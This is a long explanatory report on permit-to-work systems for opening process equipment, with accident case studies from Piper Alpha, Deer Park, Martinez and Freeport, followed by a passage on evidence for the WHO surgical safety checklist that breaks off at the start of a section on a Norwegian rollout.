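The issuer and the person in charge should go to the flange together before either signs. There the issuer can check the permit against the pipe itself, make sure the tag is on the right joint and notice a welder in the next bay. An issuer who stays in the control room has to rely on drawings, which may be wrong, and on what others have said. A mix-up at this stage can be deadly, as when workers opened the wrong flange at the PEMEX Deer Park refinery in Texas in 2024.

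*Field Review of Permits*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, asks plants whether issuers sign permits in the control room without visiting the site, and whether anyone has cut the wrong pipeline despite having a permit. It also asks whether managers have worked out how long each permit takes and how many one issuer can handle.

Each signature has a different meaning. The wording below follows the Ministry's form, and the first row also draws on *Safe maintenance permits to work in isolation*, guidance from HSENI, Northern Ireland's workplace safety regulator.

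| Stage | Who signs | What the signature asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Precautions | Whoever carried them out | I have taken this precaution and understand the risks |
| Issue | Issuer | I have reviewed the whole task, the safety arrangements are in place, and the work may proceed |
| Acceptance | Person in charge | I am competent and have read the documents. My crew is competent and equipped, and knows the emergency procedures |
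| Shift handover or extension | Outgoing and incoming persons in charge, and issuer | The job has passed to a new person, or has a new expiry time |
| End of work | Person in charge | The task is complete, or I have stopped it and made it safe |
| Closure | Issuer | The permit is closed. If the task stopped early, I agree with the arrangements for leaving it |

The issuer's signature covers work that other people did, such as fitting the spades, so the form has one column for whoever applied each isolation and another for the issuer's verification. Fitters in Riley and Weyman's survey were reluctant to sign that they had done tasks such as isolations, in case someone blamed them after an accident. If a site uses signatures mainly to find someone to blame, workers have a reason to write as little as possible, and issuers may learn less about the job.

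Copies of the permit are then posted at the worksite and in a central place. The crew can check what the permit allows, and an operator about to restart the line can see that people are working on it.

### Working, stopping and handing over

Opening a joint is most dangerous when workers first loosen it. Chevron's *Start-Work Check Breaking Containment*, the oil company's form for opening equipment, has workers start with the bolts on the lower side and the side away from them, so that anything left inside should escape away from them. They keep the nuts on the studs until the seal has broken, so that they can retighten the joint and leave if gas keeps flowing. Both the worker and a separate verifier must confirm these controls before work starts.

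The crew may find that the job differs from the permit. Suppose a bolt on F-12 has seized and the quickest fix is to cut it off with a grinder. The permit does not cover sparks, and the pipe may contain scale that can catch fire. The crew should stop and ask the issuer, but 35% of the fitters in Riley and Weyman's survey said they would probably carry on and do what was needed. Another 53% said they would check with a supervisor. Few supervisors or managers expected fitters to carry on without asking.

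If work stops early, the person in charge records why, makes the area safe and prevents access. The issuer has to inspect it. The Ministry's rules are inconsistent about restarting. One paragraph requires a new permit, while another lets the issuer revalidate a suspended one. A new permit is safer after any significant break in work, because someone has to repeat the checks.

At a shift change, the people who know what the permit leaves out go off duty. UKOPA's draft describes a case in which technicians isolated a length of pipe with double valves, then found while proving the isolation that the valves were leaking and pressure was building up. At the shift change, nobody told the mechanical technicians who were due to open the pipe about the leak. Two of them were hurt when they broke a joint and hydrocarbons burst out. A breakdown at shift changeover also contributed to the Piper Alpha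 disaster of 1988.

The Ministry therefore requires the incoming authority to sign before a live permit can continue. Riley and Weyman recommended that outgoing and incoming supervisors also meet face to face. Walking to the equipment together would be better still, since seeing the leaking valve might remind a supervisor of it.

### Handing the plant back

After the fitters close F-12, they tell the issuer that the job is finished, and the issuer checks the site. The new gasket needs a leak test while the spades are still in place. Removing the spades disturbs two more joints, so those need testing too. Operators must also return every valve and vent to the right position. In one case in UKOPA's draft, workers used a vent valve to check the isolations on a 12-inch gas line and left the valve open. Gas escaped when the line came back under pressure.

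Hand-back is easy to neglect because the crew has already finished its work. Seventeen of the 19 companies in Riley and Weyman's survey had a hand-back section on their permits, but people often failed to follow it, and some fitters went home with permits in their pockets. To get permits back, one company linked them to its system for recording working time. A site can also require the permit's return before the plant restarts, which gives the control room its own reason to look for missing permits.

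### How much work one permit should cover

A sensible scope for a permit is one crew doing one task within one set of isolations. If any of those changes, the issuer needs to reassess the work. A separate permit for each bolt would be excessive. A single permit to replace all the gaskets on line 207 would save the refinery time, but the crew might reach a joint outside the spades without noticing that they were no longer protected.

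How long a permit lasts should depend on the job. Of the people Riley and Weyman interviewed, 34% said permits at their site ran for the day, which saves the issuer from estimating. The researchers recommended asking the fitter how long the job would take. Some checks expire before the permit does. Permit 418 runs until 12:30, but the crew may not break the joint after 10:15 without a new gas test.

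The compressor crew on permit 421 also relies on spade S2, so removing it as soon as the gasket is finished could send gas towards people who are not working on flange F-12. The Ministry of Defence has issuers record such links on all the related permits, and its *Register of Permits to Work* (2026) has a column for other activities affected. In Riley and Weyman's survey, 70% of responses indicated that permits did not deal with interactions between jobs. They suggested a diagram of the plant with magnetic markers for isolations and live permits, which is cheap and lets an issuer see the whole site.

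### The rush at the start of a shift

Most permits are issued at the start of the day or shift, when every crew wants to begin work. Suppose 12 crews are waiting at 07:00 and each permit takes 20 minutes, including the site visit. A single issuer will finish at 11:00. If the manager wants everyone working by 08:00, the issuer has five minutes per permit and will probably have to skip the visits. Riley and Weyman found that delay was the most common complaint in their survey. They also described permits "catching up" with work that had already begun.

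HSE suggests spreading permits over the day or providing more issuers at busy times. Some companies in the survey had the night shift prepare permits and equipment for the next day. This gets the paperwork done before the busy period, but the day issuer still has to visit the site because conditions may have changed overnight. Additional issuers shorten the queue but require more coordination, because each must know what the others have approved. The Ministry tells managers to limit the number of live permits or provide more supervision at peak times. A limit makes some crews wait, but it also protects the issuer from pressure to approve another job.

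### Paper and electronic permits

Paper permits are cheap, and a crew can read them beside the pipe, but they also introduce errors of their own. In Riley and Weyman's interviews, 38% of people said that handwriting made permits hard to read. The researchers also reported a serious accident on a site where issuers crossed out words that did not apply. The carbon copies were misaligned, so the crossed-out words looked underlined on them.

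Software can remove both problems. It can also warn an issuer that two permits rely on the same spade, or prevent one from being closed while the other is live. But it makes signing from a distance much easier, and it may let an issuer copy last month's permit in seconds. Riley and Weyman noted that writing in details makes people think about what to write, while ticking boxes does not. For hazards and precautions, most of their interviewees preferred a list of prompts with space for details. An electronic form can keep that design by leaving the details blank each time.

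The Ministry allows electronic systems under conditions that address these weaknesses. The system must authenticate its users and keep a change log that nobody can alter. Issuers may not issue a permit remotely without a site visit, and the crew must have a printed copy. There must also be a way to carry on if the system fails. HSE adds that training should cover the permit process as well as the software.

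### How often people make mistakes

According to Riley and Weyman, a 1987 HSE report found that 30% of reported incidents in the chemical industry involved maintenance, and that inadequate or missing permit systems contributed to about a fifth of those. That would be around 6% of all reported incidents. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many permits the plants issued.

In *Human Error Analysis in a Permit to Work System*, Jahangiri, Hoboubi and colleagues (2015) divided the permit process at a chemical plant in Iran into 11 main tasks and estimated the probability of error in each. They studied the four people who carried out the tasks and applied SPAR-H, a method developed for the American nuclear industry. SPAR-H starts from an error rate of 1 in 1,000 for a simple action and 1 in 100 for a task that requires diagnosis. The analyst multiplies this rate by factors for conditions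 such as stress, experience and the quality of the written procedure, then adjusts the result if a mistake in one task makes a mistake in the next more likely.

The average estimated probability of error was 0.112, or about one in nine. The highest was 0.507, for flammable gas testing by the less experienced of two site workers. Low experience multiplied the basic rate of 0.001 by 3 and a poor procedure by 5, giving 0.015. The researchers rated the dependence between gas testing and isolating the equipment as high because the same workers did both and the plant had no specific procedure for gas testing. For high dependence, the method adds 1 to the error probability and halves the result, so (1 + 0.015) ÷ 2 gives about 0.507.

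That formula can never give less than 0.5, however skilled the worker. It is normally used to estimate the chance of failing a task after failing the one before, so its results do not show that half of the plant's gas tests were wrong. The lowest printed estimate was 0.002, for oxygen and toxic gas testing by the safety officer, although the multipliers in the paper would give 0.00025.

All of these numbers are model estimates. The researchers chose the multipliers by interviewing and observing the workers, but did not count mistakes. The ranking may still help a plant decide what to fix first. Isolating process equipment scored 0.191 for the less experienced worker, while signing the permit scored 0.005. The signing figure is for a supervisor who makes an honest mistake, so it is of little use for judging one who signs without looking.

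Jahangiri and colleagues recommended that a qualified person other than the site workers test for flammable gas, following a proper procedure. In their model, this cuts the highest estimate from 0.507 to 0.064. The size of the drop comes largely from the formula, but the advice is sound because someone who has just isolated the wrong section of pipe may well test the wrong section too.

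## Accidents that happened under signed permits

A permit can be complete and signed while the crew stands at the wrong pipe, or while an operator elsewhere prepares to restart the machine. Investigators have reconstructed several such accidents in enough detail to find the step that failed. In some cases, the crew had not identified the right equipment, or nobody had verified that it was safe. In other cases, vital information was lost at a handover, or nobody was supervising at the critical moment.

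### Piper Alpha: two permits for one pump

Occidental Petroleum operated Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. On 6 July 1988 explosions and fires destroyed it, killing 165 of the 226 people on board and two rescuers. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. Most of the wreckage had sunk and key witnesses had died, so the inquiry could establish only the most likely cause of the first explosion.

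The platform had two pumps, A and B, for pushing condensate (a liquid, mostly propane) into the oil pipeline. On 6 July pump A was out of service under two permits. One covered a repair to its motor coupling that nobody had started. The other covered a test of its pressure relief valve, which fitters had already removed. *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018) explains that the valve belonged one floor up, about 15 metres from the pump, so anyone at the pump was unlikely to notice it was missing. The fitters had closed the open pipe with a blind flange, a metal cover bolted over the end, but nobody had tested it for leaks. According to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*, they had probably tightened the bolts only by hand because they expected to put the valve back during the same shift.

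No crane was available to lift the valve at the end of the day, and the team decided to finish the next day instead of working overtime. The maintenance supervisor took the permit to the control room, where the operators were deep in conversation. He wrote "SUSP" (suspended) on the permit and left it on the desk. At the shift change the operators discussed the pump repair but not the valve, and neither the control room log nor the maintenance log mentioned the valve, according to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Building Process Safety Culture* (2005), which summarises Cullen's report.

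Pump B stopped at about 21:45 and would not restart. The night shift knew that pump A was waiting for a minor repair that nobody had begun, so it was reasonable to consider using it. The people restarting pump A did not know about the separate permit for its valve. The two permits did not refer to each other, and suspended permits were kept in the safety office, sorted by trade rather than location, so even someone who looked up pump A there could have missed the valve permit. Steve Rae, an electrician who survived, gave a slightly different account in the National Academies' *The Piper Alpha and the Deepwater Horizon* (2018), saying that the valve permit was not in the correct filing tray.

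They could put the pump back into service by reconnecting its electricity and the air supply to its valves, because nobody had locked the valves shut. Condensate escaped from the blind flange and exploded at about 22:00. The inquiry thought as little as 30 kg might have leaked. Most of the deaths came later, as gas pipelines from other platforms ruptured and fed the fire. The permit failure therefore explains how the disaster began better than it explains the number of deaths.

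The valve permit correctly stated that pump A was not ready for use. A cross-reference on the repair permit would have helped anyone who read that permit before restarting the pump. Padlocks on the isolation valves would have stopped even someone who had read neither permit. Cullen recommended that every permit system include locking and tagging isolation valves (Vielvoye, 1990).

### How people signed permits on the platform

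Occidental's procedure required maintenance and operations staff to inspect the site together before signing off a permit. But sign-off came at the end of the shift, when the operators were busy with handover. Maintenance staff got into the habit of signing the permit and leaving it in the control room or safety office. The supervisor who left the valve permit on the desk was doing what others often did. Moving sign-off half an hour earlier might have achieved more than reminding people of the rule.

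Other parts of the procedure had lapsed. Permits often lacked signatures or gas test results, and operations staff often suspended or closed them without visiting the site. The Center for Chemical Process Safety quotes the finding that people "knowingly and flagrantly disregarded" the procedure. Rae recalled that when he needed a signature on an electrical isolation permit and found nobody in the control room, he would get a coffee and wait.

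Managers assumed that they "knew that things were going all right" with the system. The lead safety operator monitored it and reported no problems, and managers did not check for themselves. Cullen criticised them for treating the absence of complaints as a sign that it worked.

The lack of reported problems was weak evidence that the permit system worked, because an unchecked permit usually does no harm. The fitters do the job properly, nobody restarts the pump, and nobody has a reason to report the missed inspection. If one missed inspection in 5,000 led to a serious accident, a platform that missed 20 a week would average almost five years between accidents, which is long enough for its managers to become confident in the system.

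A senior maintenance technician had also raised concerns about permits at a meeting at corporate headquarters earlier in 1988. A contract rigger had died on the platform in September 1987, in an accident that revealed weaknesses in permits and shift handovers. Occidental had pleaded guilty in a case over a worker's death to which a permit problem had contributed, but it had not substantially improved the permit system.

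Outside inspectors did not correct the managers' view. The Department of Energy inspected the platform in June 1987 and again in June 1988, a few weeks before the disaster. Cullen called these inspections "superficial to the point of being little use" as a test of safety, even allowing for the inspectors' reliance on samples. Macleod and Richardson report that his inquiry found that the permit procedure was inadequate, people did not comply with it, they had too little training and no one monitored it.

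### Deer Park: one permit for 15 blinds

The accident at the PEMEX refinery in Deer Park, Texas, began with a more routine job, the removal of blinds, which are plates that close off pipes. The refinery's Amine Unit had two identical sets of equipment, ARU6 and ARU7, which separated hydrogen sulphide from a liquid. Operators had emptied and isolated ARU6 for maintenance, while ARU7 kept running. Repcon, a contractor, had fitted 15 blinds to ARU6, and on 10 October 2024 a different Repcon crew came to remove them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Hydrogen Sulfide Release at PEMEX Deer Park Refinery* (2026) reconstructs what happened next.

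At 08:18 an operator issued one permit for all 15 blinds. He walked through the unit with the foreman and the four boilermakers who would do the work. At the first 13 locations he opened drains, checked gauges and tested the air to show them that the pipes were no longer under pressure. He did not do this at the last two, which were on pipes for acid gas, a mixture of about 90% hydrogen sulphide and 10% carbon dioxide. He expected to be there when the crew opened those. He watched the crew remove 12 blinds and then left to do other work. At about 15:30 he briefed the next operator and went home.

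Later that afternoon, two boilermakers climbed without an operator to Blind 407, one of the last two. They faced two identical, unlabelled pipes five feet apart. One belonged to ARU6 and was empty, while the other belonged to ARU7 and contained acid gas under pressure. The blind was hard to reach, so operators had hung its tag on a railing above, where the boilermakers did not see it.

The boilermakers were mainly looking for a red locking device. They had spent the previous days in the nearby Sulfur Unit, where workers put these devices over the bolts wherever they installed a blind. They saw one on the ARU7 pipe and took it as the sign for Blind 407. Repcon had worked on ARU7 the week before, which may be how the device got there.

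They wore masks with a piped air supply, so they could not smell the gas. They had also taken off their personal gas detectors, as the refinery's policy allowed. They kept removing bolts until the flange burst open at 16:23. One of them died near the top of a ladder. The gas drifted into the Sulfur Unit, where it killed a worker from another company about 250 feet away. The refinery took nearly an hour to stop the release, and more than 27,000 pounds (12 tonnes) of gas escaped.

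### What the permit left open

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found the permit too broad. The refinery's own procedure allowed several jobs on one permit only if they had the same isolation, hazards and safeguards. This permit required simple respirators for the first 13 blinds and supplied air for the last two, so whoever wrote it knew the hazards differed. A separate permit for the acid gas blinds would have required another site visit just before that work. The investigators concluded that an operator would then probably have been present to identify the right pipe.

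That is plausible but not certain. The operator who had walked the route left before the crew reached Blind 407, so the task would have fallen to his replacement. The official drawing would have been little help, because it showed Blind 407 on a pipe connected to nothing. It also placed the blind next to Blind 408, which was several yards away on another platform.

The permit included the instruction "Ops present for each break", which could have served as a hold point. A break, or line break, means opening a pipe to the air. The operator said he had also told the foreman to call someone before opening the acid gas pipes. The foreman thought the instruction applied only to the first break of the morning and that he had verbal permission to carry on. The boilermakers thought the permit covered all 15 blinds without further approval.

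A clearer hold point would have specified the place and the person: "Stop before Blind 407. Do not loosen a bolt until the operator has signed here." An empty signature box would have given the foreman, or anyone else who looked at the permit, a reason to stop.

The boilermakers also did not know that part of the Amine Unit was running. The refinery had told their foreman and relied on him to tell them. They thought they were still working in a shut-down area, where every pipe was empty, so they had no reason to look for a locked valve or to check the position of the blind on the ARU7 pipe, which would have shown that it was open. One of them correctly read the positions of similar blinds in photographs after the accident, so the problem was probably not a lack of skill.

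The second death is linked to another part of the permit. A ticked box indicated that someone had reviewed conflicts with other work, but nobody had completed the form for that review. "That box probably gets checked a lot without people even thinking about it", an operator told the investigators. The form had no guidance on how to do the review. A proper review might have led managers to postpone the job until fewer people were working downwind.

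The refinery had started auditing permits because completed ones did not match its procedures. It then failed to follow the audit system, so operators continued to issue permits without input from their supervisors.

### Making the crew show which pipe they mean

Positive identification means the people responsible for the equipment and the people who will open it both confirm, at the equipment, that they mean the same item. The refinery had a good procedure for this, but it applied only to cutting and drilling pipes, so it did not cover the boilermakers, who were unbolting a flange.

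Under the cutting procedure, an operator and a separate coordinator tell the crew where to cut. The workers who will make the cut then stick two pieces of orange tape on the pipe to show where they understand the cut should be. An operator and the workers sign and date the tape during a joint visit. The operator and the coordinator also complete and sign a checklist. The permit is issued only after these steps are done.

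This procedure is useful because the workers place the tape themselves. If an operator points at a pipe and the workers nod, he cannot tell which pipe they think he means. If they put tape on the wrong pipe, he can see the mistake before anyone opens the pipe. Trevor Kletz, an expert on chemical plant safety whom the investigators quote, warned that "describing the equipment, pointing it out, or even showing it" is not enough.

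At Deer Park, signed tape would have stayed on the ARU6 flange after the operator went home. The boilermakers would have found no tape on the ARU7 flange, which might have stopped them from opening it if they had learned never to open a flange without tape. One operator suggested this rule to the investigators, with blue tape for flanges.

Workers also need to remove marks when a job is over. The night crew had marked the correct flange with a cross inside a circle when they installed the blind. But nobody was required to erase such marks, so other flanges had them too. "How do you determine which one's which?" an operator asked. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no industry standard for marking equipment that workers are about to open. It asked the American Society of Mechanical Engineers to write guidelines, including a way to remove the marks afterwards.

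The refinery has since changed its rules. Staff must hang the tag directly on the blind, and both the equipment's owner and the worker who will remove the blind must sign it before the permit is issued. Any worker who takes over must sign it too. The worker now joins the foreman on the walk-through for any permit that involves isolation. Flags and signs mark where live units begin.

The investigators made no recommendation on identification because they thought the new tagging rules were good enough, although they asked the refinery to label the pipes. The rules directly address what went wrong at Blind 407. Workers could still stop following them properly over time, for instance by signing 15 tags at the foot of the ladder before anyone hangs them.

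### Martinez and Freeport, 2025

Two similar accidents happened within eight months after the Deer Park accident. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Incident Reports* (2026) describes both, relying on the companies' own investigations.

On 1 February 2025, contractors at PBF Energy's refinery in Martinez, California, were supposed to fit a blind at one flange but unbolted another, which was connected to a running process. Hot hydrocarbons escaped and caught fire. The fire burned for three days and caused about $924 million in damage.

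People had tried to identify the flange beforehand by hanging a yellow tag and, during a walk-through, pointing it out with a laser pointer, as it was high up on a scaffold. The operator and the contractors' supervisor understood which flange it was, but the two workers did not. The contractors had no training in the refinery's tagging system. The permit described the job as a "first break", which required an operator to be present, but because of a miscommunication, none was there. When a job requires an operator, PBF now has operators issue a separate permit for each blind, and only once the workers are at the site and ready to start.

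On 20 May 2025, workers at Olin's plant in Freeport, Texas, opened the equipment named on their permit. Olin's operations team had mistakenly isolated, emptied and tagged a nearly identical system next to it instead. About 8,000 pounds of chlorine escaped, and one person was seriously hurt.

The crew needed to compare the permit with the tag and the isolation plan, because checking their location against the permit alone would not have prevented this accident. But they signed neither the tag nor the plan, and nobody walked through the job with them. The cutting procedure at Deer Park might have failed here too, if the operator and crew had both relied on the permit when they placed the tape. Positive identification has to confirm that the permit and the isolation both cover the equipment the crew is about to work on.

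### Checks that missed the hazard

Crews can also be hurt when they work on the right equipment. On 18 December 2021, an operator at AdvanSix, a chemical company in Chester, Virginia, prepared a pump for maintenance but locked its outlet valve open instead of closed. Two days later, another operator issued the permits. Employees saw the locks and tags but did not check whether the valves were closed, although an indicator on the outlet valve showed it was open. Molten plastic sprayed out and caught fire, giving a worker third-degree burns.

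In March 2021, a permit for cutting a pipe at Phillips 66's refinery in Wilmington, California, stated that the pipe had been vented and chemically cleaned. An operator tested the work area and found no flammable gas. When a worker began to cut, liquid ran out. One of the contractors thought it smelled like petrol and refused to continue. Operators tested again and found no gas, and one of them attributed the smell to a cleaning chemical. Two operators and a contractor's supervisor agreed that the liquid was mostly water.

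Two hours after the work stopped, another worker went to finish the cut, and the pipe exploded when he started the grinder. Nobody had been able to flush the pipe properly because a drain was blocked, and the gas tests had missed the vapour in the pipe. The refusal to work was a better warning than the test result, but the refinery's operations and maintenance supervisors never heard about it.

The table matches the main failures to steps in the permit procedure.

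| Step | What failed | A check that might have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Deer Park and Martinez: workers opened the wrong flange. Freeport: operators isolated the wrong system | The worker marks the item, and its owner compares the mark with the permit and the isolation plan |
| Verification | Chester: a locked valve was open. Wilmington: vapour remained in the pipe | Read the valve indicator; prove that the drain is clear and test inside the pipe |
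| Handover | Piper Alpha: the night shift did not know about the valve. Deer Park: the boilermakers did not know that the unit was partly live | The incoming operator or crew repeats back what is missing, isolated or running |
| Supervision | Deer Park and Martinez: no operator watched the opening. Piper Alpha: managers did not check the permit system themselves | A signature for each hold point; managers follow some permits to the worksite |

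Some failures could go in more than one row. The operator at Deer Park had put off verifying the last two locations until he came back to supervise the work there, so his absence removed both the verification and the supervision. He could have prevented this by verifying all 15 locations in the morning, or by leaving the last two off the permit.

### Why accident reports cannot measure how well permits work

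Investigators study permits that failed. Suppose a refinery issues 50,000 permits a year, and site visits correct a wrong location on 500 of them. On two others, the visit misses the mistake and a crew opens a live pipe. Investigators will then write two reports about failed site visits, although the visits caught more than 99% of the wrong locations. The 500 corrections may not be recorded anywhere.

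The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2026) calls the recent accidents part of a "concerning trend". Its four volumes of incident reports cover 94 serious incidents of many kinds, with 16 deaths. The reports show that this mistake keeps happening at plants run by different companies, but they do not include the number of permits issued, so readers cannot tell from them whether the failure rate is rising.

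The same problem applies to any feature the accidents share. The permit at Deer Park covered 15 blinds. If nine out of ten permits at the refinery were just as broad, a broad permit at an accident would be little evidence that breadth was dangerous. The stronger evidence is the reconstruction of how the foreman and the operator came to understand the same permit differently.

Earlier in the Deer Park job, the crew had removed 13 blinds without opening a wrong flange. Each of those blinds had a tag hung directly on it, while Blind 407 did not. But an operator had also verified the first 13 locations and watched most of the work there, and Blind 407 was beside an identical live pipe, so it is impossible to say how much difference the position of the tag made.

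The investigators support their case for standard marking with figures from other fields. American excavators who call to have buried lines marked before they dig reportedly have a 99% chance of avoiding an incident, but it is unclear how much calling helps without the figure for those who don't call. Hospitals that took part in a project had 51% fewer cases with an identifiable risk in the operating room after they adopted a set of measures against wrong-site surgery. This figure counts risks, not injuries.

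No controlled study appears to have compared accident rates at similar plants or jobs with and without permits, or with two designs of permit. No responsible manager would let a crew open a hydrogen sulphide pipe without a permit for an experiment. Comparing two kinds of tag would be more acceptable, but serious accidents are too rare to make it practical. If crews open the wrong pipe once in 100,000 jobs and a better tag halves that rate, researchers would need about 70 accidents, and so nearly 5 million jobs with each kind of tag, to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

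It would be much easier to count mistakes before anyone loosens a bolt. A plant could use signed tags on a random half of its jobs and ordinary tags on the rest, and ask each worker to point to the flange before starting. An observer who knew the correct flange would record and correct any mistake. If workers with ordinary tags pointed to the wrong flange once in 200 jobs, about 19,000 jobs across both groups would be enough to detect whether signed tags halved that rate. Several large refineries could run a trial of that size together, but it would show only whether workers identify the right flange, not whether the next shift knows what is missing from a pump.

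## Running the surgical time-out, and whether it reduces harm

Accidents under permits are too rare for plants to compare one kind of check with another. Major complications of surgery are more common, affecting about one patient in ten in some hospitals, so researchers can compare patients' outcomes with and without a checklist. They have done so for several hundred thousand people, and their results conflict.

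### From sign in to sign out

The WHO checklist has 19 items in three stages, and the time-out is the second stage. This description follows the version that Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested in eight hospitals (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, 2009).

Sign in happens before the patient receives the anaesthetic, with at least a nurse and an anaesthetist present. They confirm that the patient has verified their own identity, the operation, the site and their consent, and that someone has marked the site if it needs a mark. They check that the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is on the patient and working. They also make sure the team knows about any allergy and has prepared for a difficult airway or for blood loss of half a litre or more. Most patients cannot answer questions after the anaesthetic, so sign in is the best time to catch a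 wrong name or a wrong side.

Everyone in the theatre stops for the time-out just before the incision. In an invented example, a surgeon is about to replace the right hip of a 70-year-old woman.

| Item | Who speaks | Example | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductions | Everyone | A nurse gives her name and says she is new to this theatre | Makes it easier to speak up |
| Patient, site and procedure | Whole team | The name and "right hip" match the wristband, the consent form and the mark | Fact |
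| Critical steps, duration, blood loss | Surgeon | Two hours. Old screws may be hard to remove. Expects to lose 600 ml of blood | Discussion |
| Concerns about this patient | Anaesthetist | A narrowed heart valve, so her blood pressure must not drop suddenly | Discussion |
| Sterility, equipment, other concerns | Nurses | The instruments are sterile, but the longer screwdriver has not arrived | Both |
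| Antibiotics within the past hour | Whoever gave them | Given at 08:40; incision due at 09:05 | Fact |
| Images on display | Surgeon | The X-ray on the screen has her name on it and shows the right hip | Fact |

Staff can check the answer to a question of fact against a record or the patient's body, and the main danger is that someone answers from memory instead. If the surgeon says "right hip" and three colleagues agree without looking at the consent form, they have not independently checked the site.

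The team cannot check the discussion items against a record. These items are useful if somebody acts on them, for instance if the anaesthetist hears that the expected blood loss is 600 ml and sends for blood. A nurse who replies "no concerns" may have thought about it carefully or not at all, and the rest of the team cannot easily tell which. Rapolti (2024) describes two corresponding ways the checklist might work: directly, by standardising what every team does, and indirectly, by encouraging a culture of safety.

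Sign out takes place after the operation, before the patient leaves the theatre. The nurse reads aloud the recorded name of the operation and confirms that the team has counted the needles, sponges and instruments and labelled any specimen with the patient's name. The nurse also raises any equipment problems. Then the surgeon, nurse and anaesthetist discuss their main concerns about the patient's recovery. Sign out comes too late to approve the operation, but the team can still find a missing sponge while the patient is on the table.

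Many hospitals add items to the original time-out. *Best Practices for Surgical Safety in Orthopaedics* (Mohamed, Fuad and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that also covers the tourniquet and its pressure, protection against blood clots, and a backup plan. Orthopaedic teams have good reason to add the implant too. According to the review, wrong implants made up 206 of the 460 orthopaedic "never events" (serious, preventable incidents) that NHS England recorded between 2012 and 2020. The original time-out has no separate item for the implant, so a team could complete it correctly and still fit the wrong one.

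### Eight hospitals, before and after

Haynes and colleagues studied hospitals in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara, a town in Tanzania. Between October 2007 and September 2008, they recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before introducing the checklist and another 3,955 afterwards. All were at least 16 years old, and none had heart surgery. A trained data collector at each hospital followed the patients until they went home, or for 30 days if they stayed longer.

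Major complications fell from 11.0% of patients to 7.0%, and deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. The researchers also measured how often staff took six safety steps.

| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Examined the airway and recorded the result | 64.0% | 77.2% |
| Used a pulse oximeter | 93.6% | 96.8% |
| Placed enough drips, if expecting heavy bleeding | 58.1% | 63.2% |
| Gave antibiotics at the right time | 56.1% | 82.6% |
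| Confirmed patient, site and procedure aloud | 54.4% | 92.3% |
| Completed a sponge count | 84.6% | 94.6% |
| All six | 34.2% | 56.7% |

Even with the checklist, more than four patients in ten missed at least one step.

Better antibiotic timing could explain much of the improvement. Surgical wound infections fell from 6.2% to 3.4%, and Haynes and colleagues cite earlier research in which well-timed antibiotics cut such infections by between 33% and 88%. If the true figure is 88%, the change in timing alone would have lowered the infection rate to about 3.3%, enough to explain the whole fall, but if it is 33%, the rate would have fallen only to about 5.5%.

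The results from individual hospitals are harder to interpret. At one hospital in a rich country, staff took all six steps for 94% of patients before and after the hospital adopted the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The introductions and briefings may have made the difference, but the researchers could not measure how often teams did them. Or something unrelated to the checklist may have improved at the same time.

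At one of the poorer hospitals, the share of patients given antibiotics on time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. This hospital contributed a lot to the average improvement, but the complication rate across the other seven also fell, from about 10% to 7%.

### What a control group would have added

A before-and-after study can't separate the checklist's effect from the effects of other changes between the two periods. If a hospital hired an infection specialist in the month it adopted the checklist, and infections fell by a third, the figures would look the same whether the specialist, the checklist or both were responsible. Haynes and colleagues did not follow similar hospitals without the checklist over the same months, which would have shown how much improvement to expect anyway.

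The researchers gave several reasons for believing their result. The study lasted less than a year, which is a short time for surgery to improve this much on its own. Surgical outcomes tracked by a large American programme had not changed substantially in 2007. The fall in complications and deaths also remained significant when they removed any one hospital from the analysis.

These are good answers to the suggestion that surgery was slowly getting safer everywhere, but they do not address other changes that came with the checklist. The researchers told each hospital's local leader where its care was falling short, and that feedback might have helped without any checklist. Three hospitals also had to change where staff gave antibiotics. A hospital that only puts up a checklist poster is not repeating what these hospitals did.

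Staff also knew they were taking part in a WHO project, and people often work more carefully when they think someone is watching (the Hawthorne effect). Results were similar whether or not a data collector was in the theatre, which is some reassurance, but staff knew about the project either way. The data collectors also knew which period they were in, which could influence their judgement of whether a wound was infected but is unlikely to affect a count of deaths.

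### Ontario's 101 hospitals

Ontario's adoption of surgical checklists tested them under ordinary conditions. From July 2010, the province's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. For *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues asked each hospital when it had started using one. They then compared operations in the three-month period ending three months before that date with operations in the three-month period beginning three months after it.

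The comparison covered 101 hospitals, with 109,341 procedures before and 106,370 after. Adjusted for differences between patients, the death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. Unplanned returns to the operating theatre fell from 1.94% to 1.78%, while blood clots in deep veins became more common.

The non-significant result for deaths does not show that there was no effect. The odds ratio for death was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. Because death after surgery is rare, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the two death rates, so the data are compatible with anything from 20% fewer deaths to 3% more. At the earlier death rate, about 755 of the 106,370 patients would have died, so the interval runs from roughly 150 fewer deaths in three months to 23 more.

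Even the small difference that Urbach and colleagues observed would be worth having if the checklist caused it. A fall of 0.06 percentage points is one fewer death in about 1,700 operations. If the checklist takes three minutes, that is about 83 hours of theatre time for each life saved.

The study does rule out an effect in Ontario as large as the one in the eight hospitals, where deaths fell by nearly half and complications by about a third. The confidence interval for complications in Ontario extends only to a 10% reduction in the odds.

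The Ontario study had no control group either, so a general worsening of outcomes could have hidden a benefit. Urbach and colleagues thought this unlikely because surgical outcomes tend to improve over time. More seriously, they identified complications from administrative records, which is less accurate than following patients or reading their charts. The records are more reliable for deaths, readmissions and length of stay than for complications. Readmissions did not fall, and the average stay shortened by only 0.04 days, or about an hour.

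### A randomised rollout in Norway

Hospitals find it difficult to run an ordinary randomised trial of a checklist. A surgeon who has used the checklist for one patient will probably still remember to ask about antibiotics when treating the next patient without it. Hospital managers may also consider it wrong to withhold a check they expect to help.

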